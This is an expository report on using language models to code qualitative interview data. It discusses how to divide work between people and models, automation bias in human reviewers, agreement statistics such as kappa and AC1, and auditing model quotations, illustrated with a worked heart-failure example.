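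### Five ways to divide the work

The easiest arrangement to start with is for the model to code first and people to edit its codes. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, a 2026 study of researchers working with a model on material about Ghanaian education, found that the model was most reliable when its codes reused participants' own words. The researchers repeatedly had to correct overly literal codes and restore the sense of professional strain that neutral wording had removed. Editing also takes longer when the model assigns more codes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model assigned 2.33 codes per interview segment and a human annotator 1.85, which gives an editor about a quarter more to check. The main weakness of this arrangement is that editors start from the passages the model chose, and its suggestions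 may also sway their judgement.

People can instead code first and use the model to challenge their work. The Cincinnati team recommends this after letting GPT-4o develop its own codes for the focus group. Of its 137 codes, 43 matched human codes, 36 were reasonable ideas that the human coders didn't have, and 58 were illogical or had no support in the text. The 36 ideas might be worth having, but someone had to reject the 58 bad ones to get them. The main weakness of this design is that it saves no coding time. People still do all the coding, which took 34 hours for that one focus group, and then have to review the model's suggestions. The team's proposed workflow limits this work by having people code only part of the data before the model applies the finished codebook to the rest.

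A team can also have people and the model code the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers, which is called blind coding, and then measure how often they differ. This takes as much work as full human coding, and someone then has to settle the differences. Its main weakness is that people and models can agree because they share a faulty codebook or transcript. The coding may also not be fully independent. *DeTAILS* (2025) describes CollabCoder, a tool in which analysts code separately from each other but can accept a model's suggestions as they go. Two analysts who accept the same suggestion will agree even if neither would have thought of it.

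Auditing a sample takes less work, because the team decides how much to read. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (Colonel and Lin, 2025) used Llama 3.3 to mark which of 20 descriptions applied to each of 155 interviews about webcams for psychiatric assessments. Analysts can check any of the roughly 3,100 yes-or-no answers by reading a short excerpt of the transcript.

The main weakness of an audit is that a small sample can easily miss rare errors, but the choice of what to sample matters too. In the Cincinnati study, an auditor who checked 100 of the codes that GPT-4o had applied would expect to find about 38 errors, but couldn't find any of the codes the model had missed. Checking 100 of its decisions not to apply a code would reveal only about one miss. Coding 10 randomly chosen speaking turns afresh would be much more efficient, revealing about six misses and 12 wrongly applied codes.

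The fifth option is to review only the passages that software flags as difficult. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, using medical students' conversations with a simulated patient. They trained MacBERT, a small language model, on coding by medical experts and had it code 500 turns. The system flagged 44 turns because MacBERT's confidence was below 60% or it had chosen a rare code. An expert reviewed these in about 45 minutes, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.62 to 0.66. When GPT-4o made the decisions without the expert, kappa stayed at 0.62.

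The review produced a modest gain for modest effort. Its main weakness is that the expert never sees mistakes the model made with high confidence. Four of the 500 turns were questions that followed up a diagnostic clue, and agreement on that code was zero both before and after the review. MacBERT had probably given those turns a common code with high confidence, so neither rule would have flagged them.

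### Using disagreement between models

Another way to flag passages for review is to run several models and select the passages on which they disagree. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether experts also find these passages difficult. They recruited five specialists to recode texts from two of the political science studies, one about climate change as a security issue and one about fiscal policy. For each study, the specialists coded the 10 texts on which the 13 models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least.

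Pairs of experts gave the same answer 93% of the time where the models agreed and 60% of the time where they disagreed. These were yes-or-no questions, so random answers would have matched about 50% of the time. Disagreement between models therefore seems to be a good way to find passages that need a clearer definition or have more than one reasonable reading. But sending such a passage to a single expert may not settle it, since the next expert could easily give the other answer. The test also used only 40 political texts and fixed codes, so the percentages may be quite different for patient interviews.

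The filter has a bigger gap on the texts where the models agreed. On these texts, the models gave the same answer as each other 98.6% of the time but matched the experts only 89.5% of the time. Some of the difference is because the experts didn't fully agree among themselves. Even so, a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would see almost none of these texts and would miss any that the models all got wrong in the same way.

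Suppose three models each misread 100 of 1,000 passages on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, the models will disagree on about 270 passages, and all three will be wrong on about one. If they all misread the same 100 passages, they will never disagree, and a reviewer who reads only the disagreements will see none of the errors.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Such shared errors were more common among models from the same developer, so it makes sense to use models from different developers. They were also more common among accurate models, so although better models should make fewer mistakes, this filter may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

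Checking only the passages where models disagree can miss errors that all the models make. With patient interviews, they might all interpret "I leave out the water pill" as forgetfulness, work from the same mistranslation, or skip the same passage. If every model had left out the Ugandan woman's sentence about suicide, this filter would not have flagged it. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers code a random sample by hand before using disagreements to choose further texts. For interviews, someone should also check a random sample of the unflagged passages and read some transcripts in full.

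### An invented study of 30 interviews

Suppose a team interviews 30 people with heart failure about their pills, for about 45 minutes each. The team consists of a senior analyst, a pharmacist and two junior researchers, Mina and Joe. They might divide the work like this, with invented but plausible hours:

| Step | Who | What they do | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senior analyst, pharmacist | Agree on the research question and interview guide | 6 |
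| 2 | Mina | Check all 30 transcripts against the recordings, including the speaker labels | 30 |
| 3 | Senior analyst, Mina, Joe | Read eight whole transcripts, code them separately by hand, then write the codebook together | 60 |
| 4 | Joe | Code four more transcripts by hand, then write the prompt and test it on them | 20 |
| 5 | Joe | Run two models from different developers on the other 18 transcripts | 2 |
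| 6 | Mina, Joe | Review passages on which the models disagree, and a random sample of the rest | 14 |
| 7 | Senior analyst | Read six of the 18 transcripts whole, chosen at random, before looking at the models' codes | 9 |
| 8 | Mina, pharmacist | Merge the codes, keeping the passages behind each one and a list of codes that apply to only one patient | 10 |
| 9 | Senior analyst, pharmacist | Build themes from the coded passages, and reread the whole transcripts of patients who don't fit | 20 |
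| 10 | Joe | Check every quotation in the report, who said it and the lines around it | 5 |

Steps 3 to 10 take 140 hours. Analysing all 30 interviews by hand would take about 200 hours, based on the rate of just under seven hours per interview implied by Yi and colleagues' estimate. The team saves roughly 30% of the time, which is useful but much less than a ten-minute analysis would save.

For step 6, suppose the 18 transcripts contain 720 passages and the models disagree on 150. Mina and Joe review those, plus 60 of the other 570, and spend about four minutes on each passage.

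Suppose that the patient who skips the water pill is among the 18. If one model codes the sentence as "forgets doses" and the other as "skips doses on purpose", Mina or Joe will see it in step 6. If both choose "forgets doses", nothing flags it. The random sample has about a one-in-ten chance of including it, and the senior analyst has a one-in-three chance of reading that transcript in step 7. The senior analyst will most likely find the mistake in step 9, when they read the passages under "forgets doses" and see that this patient remembered the pill.

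If neither model codes the sentence, it won't be among the passages in step 9, and there is only about a 40% chance that the random sample or the six whole transcripts will include it. The odds are better for anything that several patients mention. If three of the 18 mention skipping pills before travelling, there is a 73% chance that the senior analyst will read at least one of their transcripts in step 7. Mina has listened to all 30 interviews, so the team should ask her what is missing before it settles on the themes.

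The senior analyst could also read the other 12 transcripts, which would take another 18 hours. The analysis would still take well under 200 hours, and the extra time is probably worth it if a hospital is going to change its service because of the findings.

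## How seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

In the invented heart failure study, Mina and Joe review passages with the models' codes already on the screen. Suppose Mina reads "I leave out the water pill" next to the code "poor adherence". The code is wrong but partly true, since the patient does skip a pill. If Mina only asks whether the code is acceptable, she could easily approve it. Without the code, she would have had to work out what the sentence was about, and might have written "skips diuretic when travelling".

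Several codes are usually defensible for the same passage. A coder working alone has to choose one, while a reviewer who sees the model's choice only has to decide whether it is defensible. Some of the software engineering researchers in Ornelas and colleagues' study worried about agreeing with a code "without being analytical".

Seeing the model's answer first can bias a reviewer in two overlapping ways. Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The machine may matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their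 accuracy suffered to a similar extent either way. A team in which a senior researcher approves a junior researcher's codes may therefore have much the same problem without using any AI.

### An experiment with 410 reviewers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions change people's coding. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. The main dataset was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, which the crowdworkers coded using a codebook of 20 labels that community workers had written. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

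The control group saw only the quotation and the possible labels. Three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) had chosen. One group saw them listed as "Suggested tags", and another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". The third group saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. All three groups could ignore the suggestions.

In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. The results for those groups were close, so telling people that the labels came from AI can't have made much difference. Highlighting GPT-4's labels in the form also raised the share that all five people chose, from 8% in the control group to 38%.

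People who saw suggestions took longer, averaging 78 or 79 seconds per quotation with a list and 66 seconds with highlighting, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. They may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the control group wasn't asked. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better on questions that checked their basic understanding of the task.

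The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when the control group's labels were treated as correct, and 0.79 when the labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a list were used instead. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A clinical team that corrects a model's codes and then measures the model's agreement with the corrected version is partly comparing the model with itself.

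The change could easily affect a study's findings. The codebook had three labels for personal motives behind health decisions. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was by far the least common, with 4 quotations against 16 for "getting back to normal". Among people who saw the list of suggestions, it had 19, as many as "getting back to normal". A health department might conclude from the control group's labels that publishing more vaccine data would sway few people, but from the other group's labels that it would be a good idea.

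An appendix gives GPT-4's count for this label as 12, so people may have added it to at least seven quotations without a suggestion from the model. But that count doesn't fit the F1 scores that Schroeder and colleagues report for the label, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

The experiment also doesn't show that the suggestions made the coding worse. Without help, the crowdworkers agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and parts of the codebook were confusing. For example, it defined "reducing barriers" as the speaker mentioning a barrier or struggle. GPT-4 may have been right about some labels that the control group missed, and only a comparison with expert coding could settle that. But the results of having five people check every label clearly depended heavily on whether they had seen GPT-4's suggestions first.

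### The medical students in Houston

The closest test with patient interviews is the Houston heart failure study, published in its final version in September 2026 as *Automated Health Care Thematic Analysis Using a Multiagent Large Language Model* (Xu, Amjad and colleagues). It used older models, GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and QwQ-32B from March 2025. In its CoTI system, the Instructor agent refines the instructions, the Thematizer agent picks out excerpts and codes each transcript, and the CodebookGenerator agent groups the codes into themes.

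Two senior investigators coded the interviews independently and developed themes, and two more reviewed the transcripts and refined those themes. Their work served as the reference coding. The four junior investigators, all medical students, covered seven of the 12 transcripts between them. They coded their transcripts by hand, then used CoTI on the same ones and typed in feedback until they were satisfied.

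Software then scored how close each set of codes was in meaning to the senior investigators' codes. In many cases CoTI alone came closer than the students did by hand, and combining the two added little. On four transcripts where CoTI alone had scored roughly 0.35 to 0.40, the students' feedback brought its codes closer to the senior investigators'. On three where it had scored at least 0.45, the feedback tended to move them further away. In many transcripts the feedback also helped CoTI find slightly more of the excerpts the senior investigators had chosen, but it usually led CoTI to pick more excerpts they hadn't chosen as well.

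Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The students may have shown automation bias, since most of them rated CoTI's accuracy and trustworthiness highly. Or the remaining differences between CoTI and the senior investigators may have depended on clinical knowledge that the students also lacked. For instance, the senior investigators had a theme about logistics, which covered transport, refills and finding the right pharmacy. CoTI had no equivalent, and someone who has rarely dealt with patients after discharge might not notice the omission.

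The study can't separate these explanations. A student who accepts "poor adherence" because CoTI produced it and a student who thinks it is right will both leave it in place. The team could have planted errors that the students certainly knew enough to catch, or asked senior investigators to use the same tool. The students' hand coding might also help. If a student found a code by hand and then accepted a CoTI list without it, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, but Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They mention only over-reliance in the abstract, but concede in the discussion that they can't rule out inexperience or poor feedback.

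Automation bias also can't explain why some scores fell, because a student who accepted everything would have left CoTI's codes unchanged. Chance may partly explain the drops, since GPT-4o mini produces somewhat different codes each time it runs. A fresh run will tend to raise unusually low scores and lower unusually high ones, which is the pattern in these seven transcripts. The students also couldn't edit the codes directly, so a sensible comment could still have led the model to write a worse list.

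The students' ratings don't help much in deciding. One student gave CoTI the highest rating for trust but said it had missed codes in every transcript. Another trusted it less than the others did, even though CoTI's codes were closer to the senior codes than the student's own codes were.

### Whether experts are less affected

Crowdworkers and medical students might be unusually easy to influence. In the best-known test with specialists, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

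According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but the most experienced group had only five people. The figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how far the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from what the radiologists would have managed alone. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate in the study was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

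In other imaging studies, experience gave readers more protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without it. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy remained stable.

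Reviewers can be misled when the AI fails to flag something, too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Similarly, when the AI leaves a transcript passage uncoded, a reviewer could easily assume there is nothing to find.

Experienced interview analysts may find it harder to review a model's answer than experienced radiologists do. A specialist can often see that a bulge in a blood vessel is normal, while a code like "poor adherence" is inadequate without being plainly false. Sánchez also offers the untested hypothesis that AI helps most where people can check its output easily. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Checking a theme seems closer to checking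 a diagnosis.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy specialists assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one transcript alone and another with suggestions from the January 2024 version of GPT-4. The table gives their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, and their speed in words per minute.

| Expert | Agreement alone | Agreement with suggestions | Speed alone | Speed with suggestions |
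|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

Average agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of the speed comparison because of interruptions. The other three more than doubled their average speed, from 96 to 225 words per minute. Adults typically read at around 240 words per minute, so that pace left little time to think about what a paragraph means, and the third expert went faster than most people read.

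The effect also appeared when the experts drew up the list of topics. Two of them worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22, mostly grouped or removed its topics, and ended with 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of the five was "policing and surveillance", which the experts insisted on keeping even though it covered only 6% of the text.

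This is good evidence that suggestions can sway experts as well as crowdworkers, but it comes from only four people, each of whom read some transcripts with suggestions and different ones without. They were experts in policy, not necessarily in coding interviews.

Studies with experienced qualitative researchers are less conclusive. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, three such researchers modified, deleted, rejected and added to the codes suggested by a tool built on OpenAI's models. But none of them coded the same transcript without the tool, so nobody can tell how far its suggestions shaped the codes they kept.

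In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026), two novices and two more experienced researchers coded a five-page interview by hand, then spent an hour on it with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They were fairly sceptical of the model. One noticed that it had found eight excerpts but listed ten when assigning codes. But Ngo and colleagues measured what the researchers thought of the tool, not how much their coding changed. Scepticism may not prevent anchoring, since the experts in Choi and colleagues' study also questioned GPT-4's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

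If newer models make fewer mistakes, accepting their codes does less damage. But a reviewer who has approved 200 good codes in a row has more reason to trust the model than the radiologists had after 10 correct suggestions, and may be less likely to notice the next bad one. None of these coding experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

### What might reduce the effect

Researchers have proposed many more remedies than they have tested.

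| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces reliance on the model |
|---|---|
| Telling reviewers that suggestions come from AI | Tested with crowdworkers, with little effect |
| Warning reviewers about anchoring | Tested with six analysts, with little effect |
| Training people in the limits of AI | Trained doctors were still misled, but the trial had no untrained group |
| Coding blind before seeing the model's answer | In use, but not compared with seeing the model first |
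| Planting errors | Used to measure reliance, but not tested as a remedy |
| Requiring a search for contrary passages | In use, but not tested |
| Recording changes made after seeing the model | In use, but not tested |

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of warning analysts about anchoring. Six analysts assigned topics to school improvement plans. Their agreement with a language model was 55% when they worked alone, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they saw its suggestions and were explicitly told to be sceptical because of anchoring. They worked about a quarter faster with the warning than with suggestions alone, when one would hope for them to slow down, but they always did the warned condition last and may just have had more practice.

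Training does not seem to reliably protect reviewers from the model's errors either. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received model advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of its cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the errors from affecting the doctors' reasoning.

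There is a stronger case for blind coding, in which the senior analyst codes a transcript before opening the model's version. The model can't have influenced that first answer. The analyst may still drift towards the model afterwards, but the team can see the change because it keeps a copy of the original coding. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 mammography study, used this arrangement with ten radiology residents. They read each case alone and then again with the AI, and the researchers compared the changes with an expert consensus. This design can show whether seeing the AI helped or harmed the residents' readings, but not whether reading alone first made them less dependent on it, because no group saw the AI from the start.

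Keeping at least one person away from the model's output until the team discusses its themes takes less work than coding every transcript blind. In Akter and colleagues' study, the six analysts' final list had 13 topics, five of which the model had missed. They credit the discussion, but two of the six analysts had drawn up their list without the model, and their contribution may have mattered more. If everyone has seen the same suggestions, a discussion might not uncover many of the topics the model missed.

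Planted errors would show how carefully someone is reviewing. Suppose Joe secretly changes 20 correct codes to wrong ones, and Mina catches 14 of them, or 70%. If she also corrects 35 of the models' own errors, and these were about as hard to spot, the models probably made around 50 errors, of which about 15 remain. Joe must then undo the six planted errors she missed. He should also delete some correct codes, because spotting a wrong code doesn't show that Mina would notice a missing one. The main difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. If they are more obvious than the models' errors, Joe will overestimate the share of the models' errors that Mina catches, so he should copy mistakes the models made during the pilot.

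If reviewers were required to search for contrary passages, Mina would have to look for patients who remembered a pill and chose not to take it, instead of asking whether the passages under "forgets doses" fit. Researchers already do something similar. *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, an interview study in which Claude Sonnet 4 ran a parallel analysis, looked for cases that didn't fit its themes. *Impact of Community-Oriented Medical Education on Medical Students’ Perceptions* asked ChatGPT 5 to suggest such cases. Using the model is quicker, but it may miss the same passages it missed when coding, so a person should search some of the transcripts too.

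The medical education team also recorded whether it adopted, refined or rejected each of ChatGPT's suggestions. Keeping such a record takes little effort and makes later checks possible, but the totals are hard to interpret by themselves. If Mina accepts 98% of the codes, the model may be very good or she may have stopped reading. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override AI as a possible safety indicator, but says this still needs testing. For interviews, the record would be more useful if it included Mina's blind code where she has one, the time she spent on the passage, and the words in the transcript that changed her mind. If she replaces "skips diuretic when travelling" with "poor adherence" and can't point to any such words, the team should probably return to her first answer.

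## How agreement between the model and experts is measured

Hill and colleagues found that three AI tools agreed with an expert panel on 93.5% of coding decisions but missed about 70% of the passages the panel had marked. Both figures are correct. They differ because the agreement rate covers all coding decisions, while the miss rate covers only the passages the panel had marked.

In a two-hour focus group in July 2025, seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a planned AI tool for encouraging physical activity. A panel of three researchers read the transcript, wrote 10 codes and decided whether each code applied to each of 124 segments of participants' speech. The panel answered yes in about 97 of these 1,240 decisions (7.8%).

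Two other researchers then applied the same codebook. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that takes ChatGPT through a coding task) did the same in October 2025. The two researchers and the models all coded blind, and the researchers also knew nothing about the study's background.

### Seven measures from one table

Suppose a model makes the same 1,240 decisions, with error rates close to the average of the three tools:

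| | Panel applied the code | Panel did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applied the code | 29 found | 23 false positives | 52 |
| Model did not | 68 missed | 1,120 correct noes | 1,188 |
| Total | 97 | 1,143 | 1,240 |

The next table shows this model's scores on seven common measures. The last column shows the scores of a coder who answers "no" every time.

| Measure | Formula | Model | Coder who marks nothing |
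|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | (found + correct noes) ÷ all decisions | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Sensitivity | found ÷ (found + missed) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Specificity | correct noes ÷ (correct noes + false positives) | 0.98 | 1 |
| F1 | 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + false positives) | 0.39 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | found ÷ (found + missed + false positives) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − e) ÷ (1 − e) | 0.35 | 0 |
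| Gwet's AC1 | (a − g) ÷ (1 − g) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Percentage agreement is high for both coders because, as in the Cincinnati study, nearly all the decisions are easy noes. F1 and Jaccard similarity leave out the correct noes. F1 is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of sensitivity and precision. Precision is the share of the model's yeses that the panel agreed with (here 29 of 52, or 56%). F1 always equals 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is Jaccard similarity, so reporting both adds no information.

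Kappa and AC1 both adjust the agreement rate, *a*, for chance, but in very different ways. For kappa, *e* is the agreement expected if the two coders each marked yes at their actual rate but without regard to the text. The panel marked 7.8% of the decisions yes and the model marked 4.2%. By chance, they would agree on yes for 0.3% of the decisions and on no for 88.3%, so *e* is 88.6%. The actual agreement of 92.7% is about 4 points higher, out of a possible 11.4, which gives a kappa of 0.35.

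For AC1, *g* is 2q(1 − q), where *q* is the average of the two coders' yes rates. Here *q* is 6.0% and *g* is 11.3%. Much less of the agreement therefore counts as chance, and the model's AC1 is 0.917. The coder who marks nothing scores 0.915.

### The dispute over AC1

The case for AC1 is that kappa can be very low even when raters agree on most cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) examined clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. One pair of clinicians agreed that nine of 10 patients did not have dependent personality disorder and disagreed about the tenth. Their agreement was 90%, but kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include AC1's inventor, Kilem Gwet, concluded that AC1 was the better measure.

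Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that *g*, which AC1 uses as the chance that two unrelated coders would agree, is actually the chance that they would disagree. As a code gets rarer, unrelated coders agree more often, so a measure should correct for more chance agreement, but AC1 corrects for less. Kappa is always 0 when two coders' answers are unrelated, while AC1 can be close to 1.

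Vach and Gerke's argument is the better one for interview coding. The two clinicians never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so their results give no evidence that they can recognise it, and a kappa of 0 is reasonable. Researchers code interviews to find relevant passages, so a measure that can't distinguish a working model from one that marks nothing is of little use to them.

Vach and Gerke also warn against using kappa's verbal labels for AC1. On the most common scale, any value above 0.80 is "almost perfect", so the coder who marks nothing would get that label. Printing the four counts for each code would be better, because readers can calculate every measure in the table from them.

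### What the blinded comparison found

The actual results of Hill and colleagues' study were:

| Coder | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Kappa | AC1 | Inductive score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 91.7% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 3.64 |
| Analyst 2 | 93.8% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 4.07 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 4.07 |
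| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 3.64 |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.93 |

The two human analysts also missed most of the panel's passages. They found 28% and 41% of them, while the models found 27% to 33%. The first analyst agreed with the panel slightly less often than a coder who marked nothing would have. The models therefore did not do badly compared with these two analysts.

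Hill and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of the codes, but rarity alone can't explain a kappa as low as 0.34. Two members of the panel had a kappa of 0.93 with each other on the same codes before they settled their differences, although one of them was reviewing the other's coding instead of starting afresh, which probably raised the figure. The blinded coders and the panel often marked different passages.

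The formal test was for non-inferiority, meaning that a model is not worse than people by more than a margin chosen in advance. For deductive coding, the margin was 0.03 on AC1, roughly the variation between people in a pilot. All three models passed easily. But the analysts averaged 0.92, so a model could pass with a score slightly above 0.89, which is lower than the 0.915 a coder would get by marking nothing.

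ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet also scored significantly higher than the analysts on AC1 (p = 0.048 and 0.039), although both found a smaller share of the panel's passages than the analysts did on average. Their scores were higher because they made fewer false positives, so the scores do not show that the models were as good as the analysts at finding what patients had said.

Averages across the 10 codes also hide large differences between codes. On human versus AI interaction in healthcare, the models had an average kappa of 0.50 and the analysts 0.11. The analysts did better on privacy, with 0.64 against the models' 0.45. On collaborative involvement, Claude's kappa was −0.05, which probably means that it matched none of the panel's passages. Each code applied to only about 10 segments, so these figures are very uncertain. For example, ChatGPT-5's kappa for privacy was 0.46, with a 95% confidence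 interval from −0.01 to 0.79.

A model that misses 70% of the passages can miss a much smaller share of the themes. If it has an independent 70% chance of missing each passage, it will miss all 10 passages for a typical code only about 3% of the time, but it will miss both passages for a code that occurs twice 49% of the time. Low sensitivity is therefore most dangerous for rare remarks, and it also distorts any count of how often something came up.

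For the inductive task, the panel agreed on 14 codes of its own, and a researcher scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on how well it matched each code. The margin here was half a point below the analysts' average score of 3.86.

Only ChatGPT-5 passed (p = 0.043). QualiGPT also averaged higher than the analysts, but it failed because its 14 scores varied too widely, from 1 to 5, to rule out a real shortfall. Claude 4 Sonnet had the same average as the first analyst and also failed. Its lowest score was a 1 for fragmented care, on which ChatGPT-5 and the first analyst both scored 5. A model that failed wasn't necessarily worse than the analysts, because 14 scores were too few to tell.

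The study used a single conversation about AI in healthcare, a subject covered extensively in models' training data. Hill and colleagues expect models to do less well on subjects that are more emotional or culturally specific.

### One audit with three error rates

A researcher also checked every quotation that the models gave as evidence in the inductive task:

| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
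|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Facilitator's speech | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | 55 | 79 |

The average error rate across the models was 1.2% when only quotations with no match counted as errors, 8.6% when quotations of the facilitators' speech also counted, and 12.4% when partial matches counted too.

The 1.2% comes from two QualiGPT quotations and isn't purely a rate of fabrication, because "no match" covered both words that were not in the transcript and words that were in it but did not support the code. The partial matches were mostly borderline cases in which the reviewer and the model might reasonably differ.

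Of the three figures, 8.6% is probably the most useful for a published study. Hill and colleagues treat quoting the facilitators as a failure to follow instructions and consider it less serious than unsupported evidence, but these quotations can still seriously misrepresent a patient. The transcript labelled the speakers, so a short script could have rejected all 14.

### How many quotations to check

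Checking every quotation is practical when there are 168, but not when there are several thousand. Suppose Mina, from the invented heart failure study, checks 60 randomly chosen quotations and finds no errors. The error rate across all the quotations is probably still above zero, because her sample could have left out the incorrect ones by chance.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for this situation, which they derived for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* quotations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

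upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 quotations, the limit is 4.9%. To get it below 1%, Mina would need 299 quotations without an error. By the same formula, Claude 4 Sonnet's result of no unmatched quotations in 79 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of quotations gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

Mina has to choose the 60 from the whole study. If she takes them all from three transcripts, she could easily miss a problem that affects a fourth, such as swapped speaker labels. The formula also holds only if she notices every error she reads. If she catches 70% of the errors planted in a test, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 7%.

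A reviewer who checks quotations is sampling from what the model produced, so she won't find a missing theme no matter how many she checks. Quotation checks measure the model's precision but not its sensitivity, which is lower when it misses themes.

Someone has to read a sample of the transcripts in full to find what the analysis missed, as the senior analyst does with six of the 18. Finding nothing new in those six is good evidence against a large gap but weak evidence against a small one.

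### Comparing themes by their wording

Researchers can compare a model's deductive coding with the experts' one decision at a time. To compare inductive analyses, they must decide whether differently worded themes, such as "pill burden" and "overwhelmed by medication", are the same, and they often use software to do this.

The software first turns each theme into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as in Bai and Finkelstein's study. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, *u* and *v*:

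cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The top of the formula multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction.

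Scoring similarity of meaning works better than counting shared words. *SFT-TA* (2025) gives the example of "healthcare access barriers" and "difficulty reaching medical services", which share no words but still get partial credit. However, texts about the same subject tend to score well even when they disagree about it. "Patients forget their pills when they travel" and "patients skip their pills when they travel" would probably get a high score, although the first suggests a phone reminder and the second a change of prescription.

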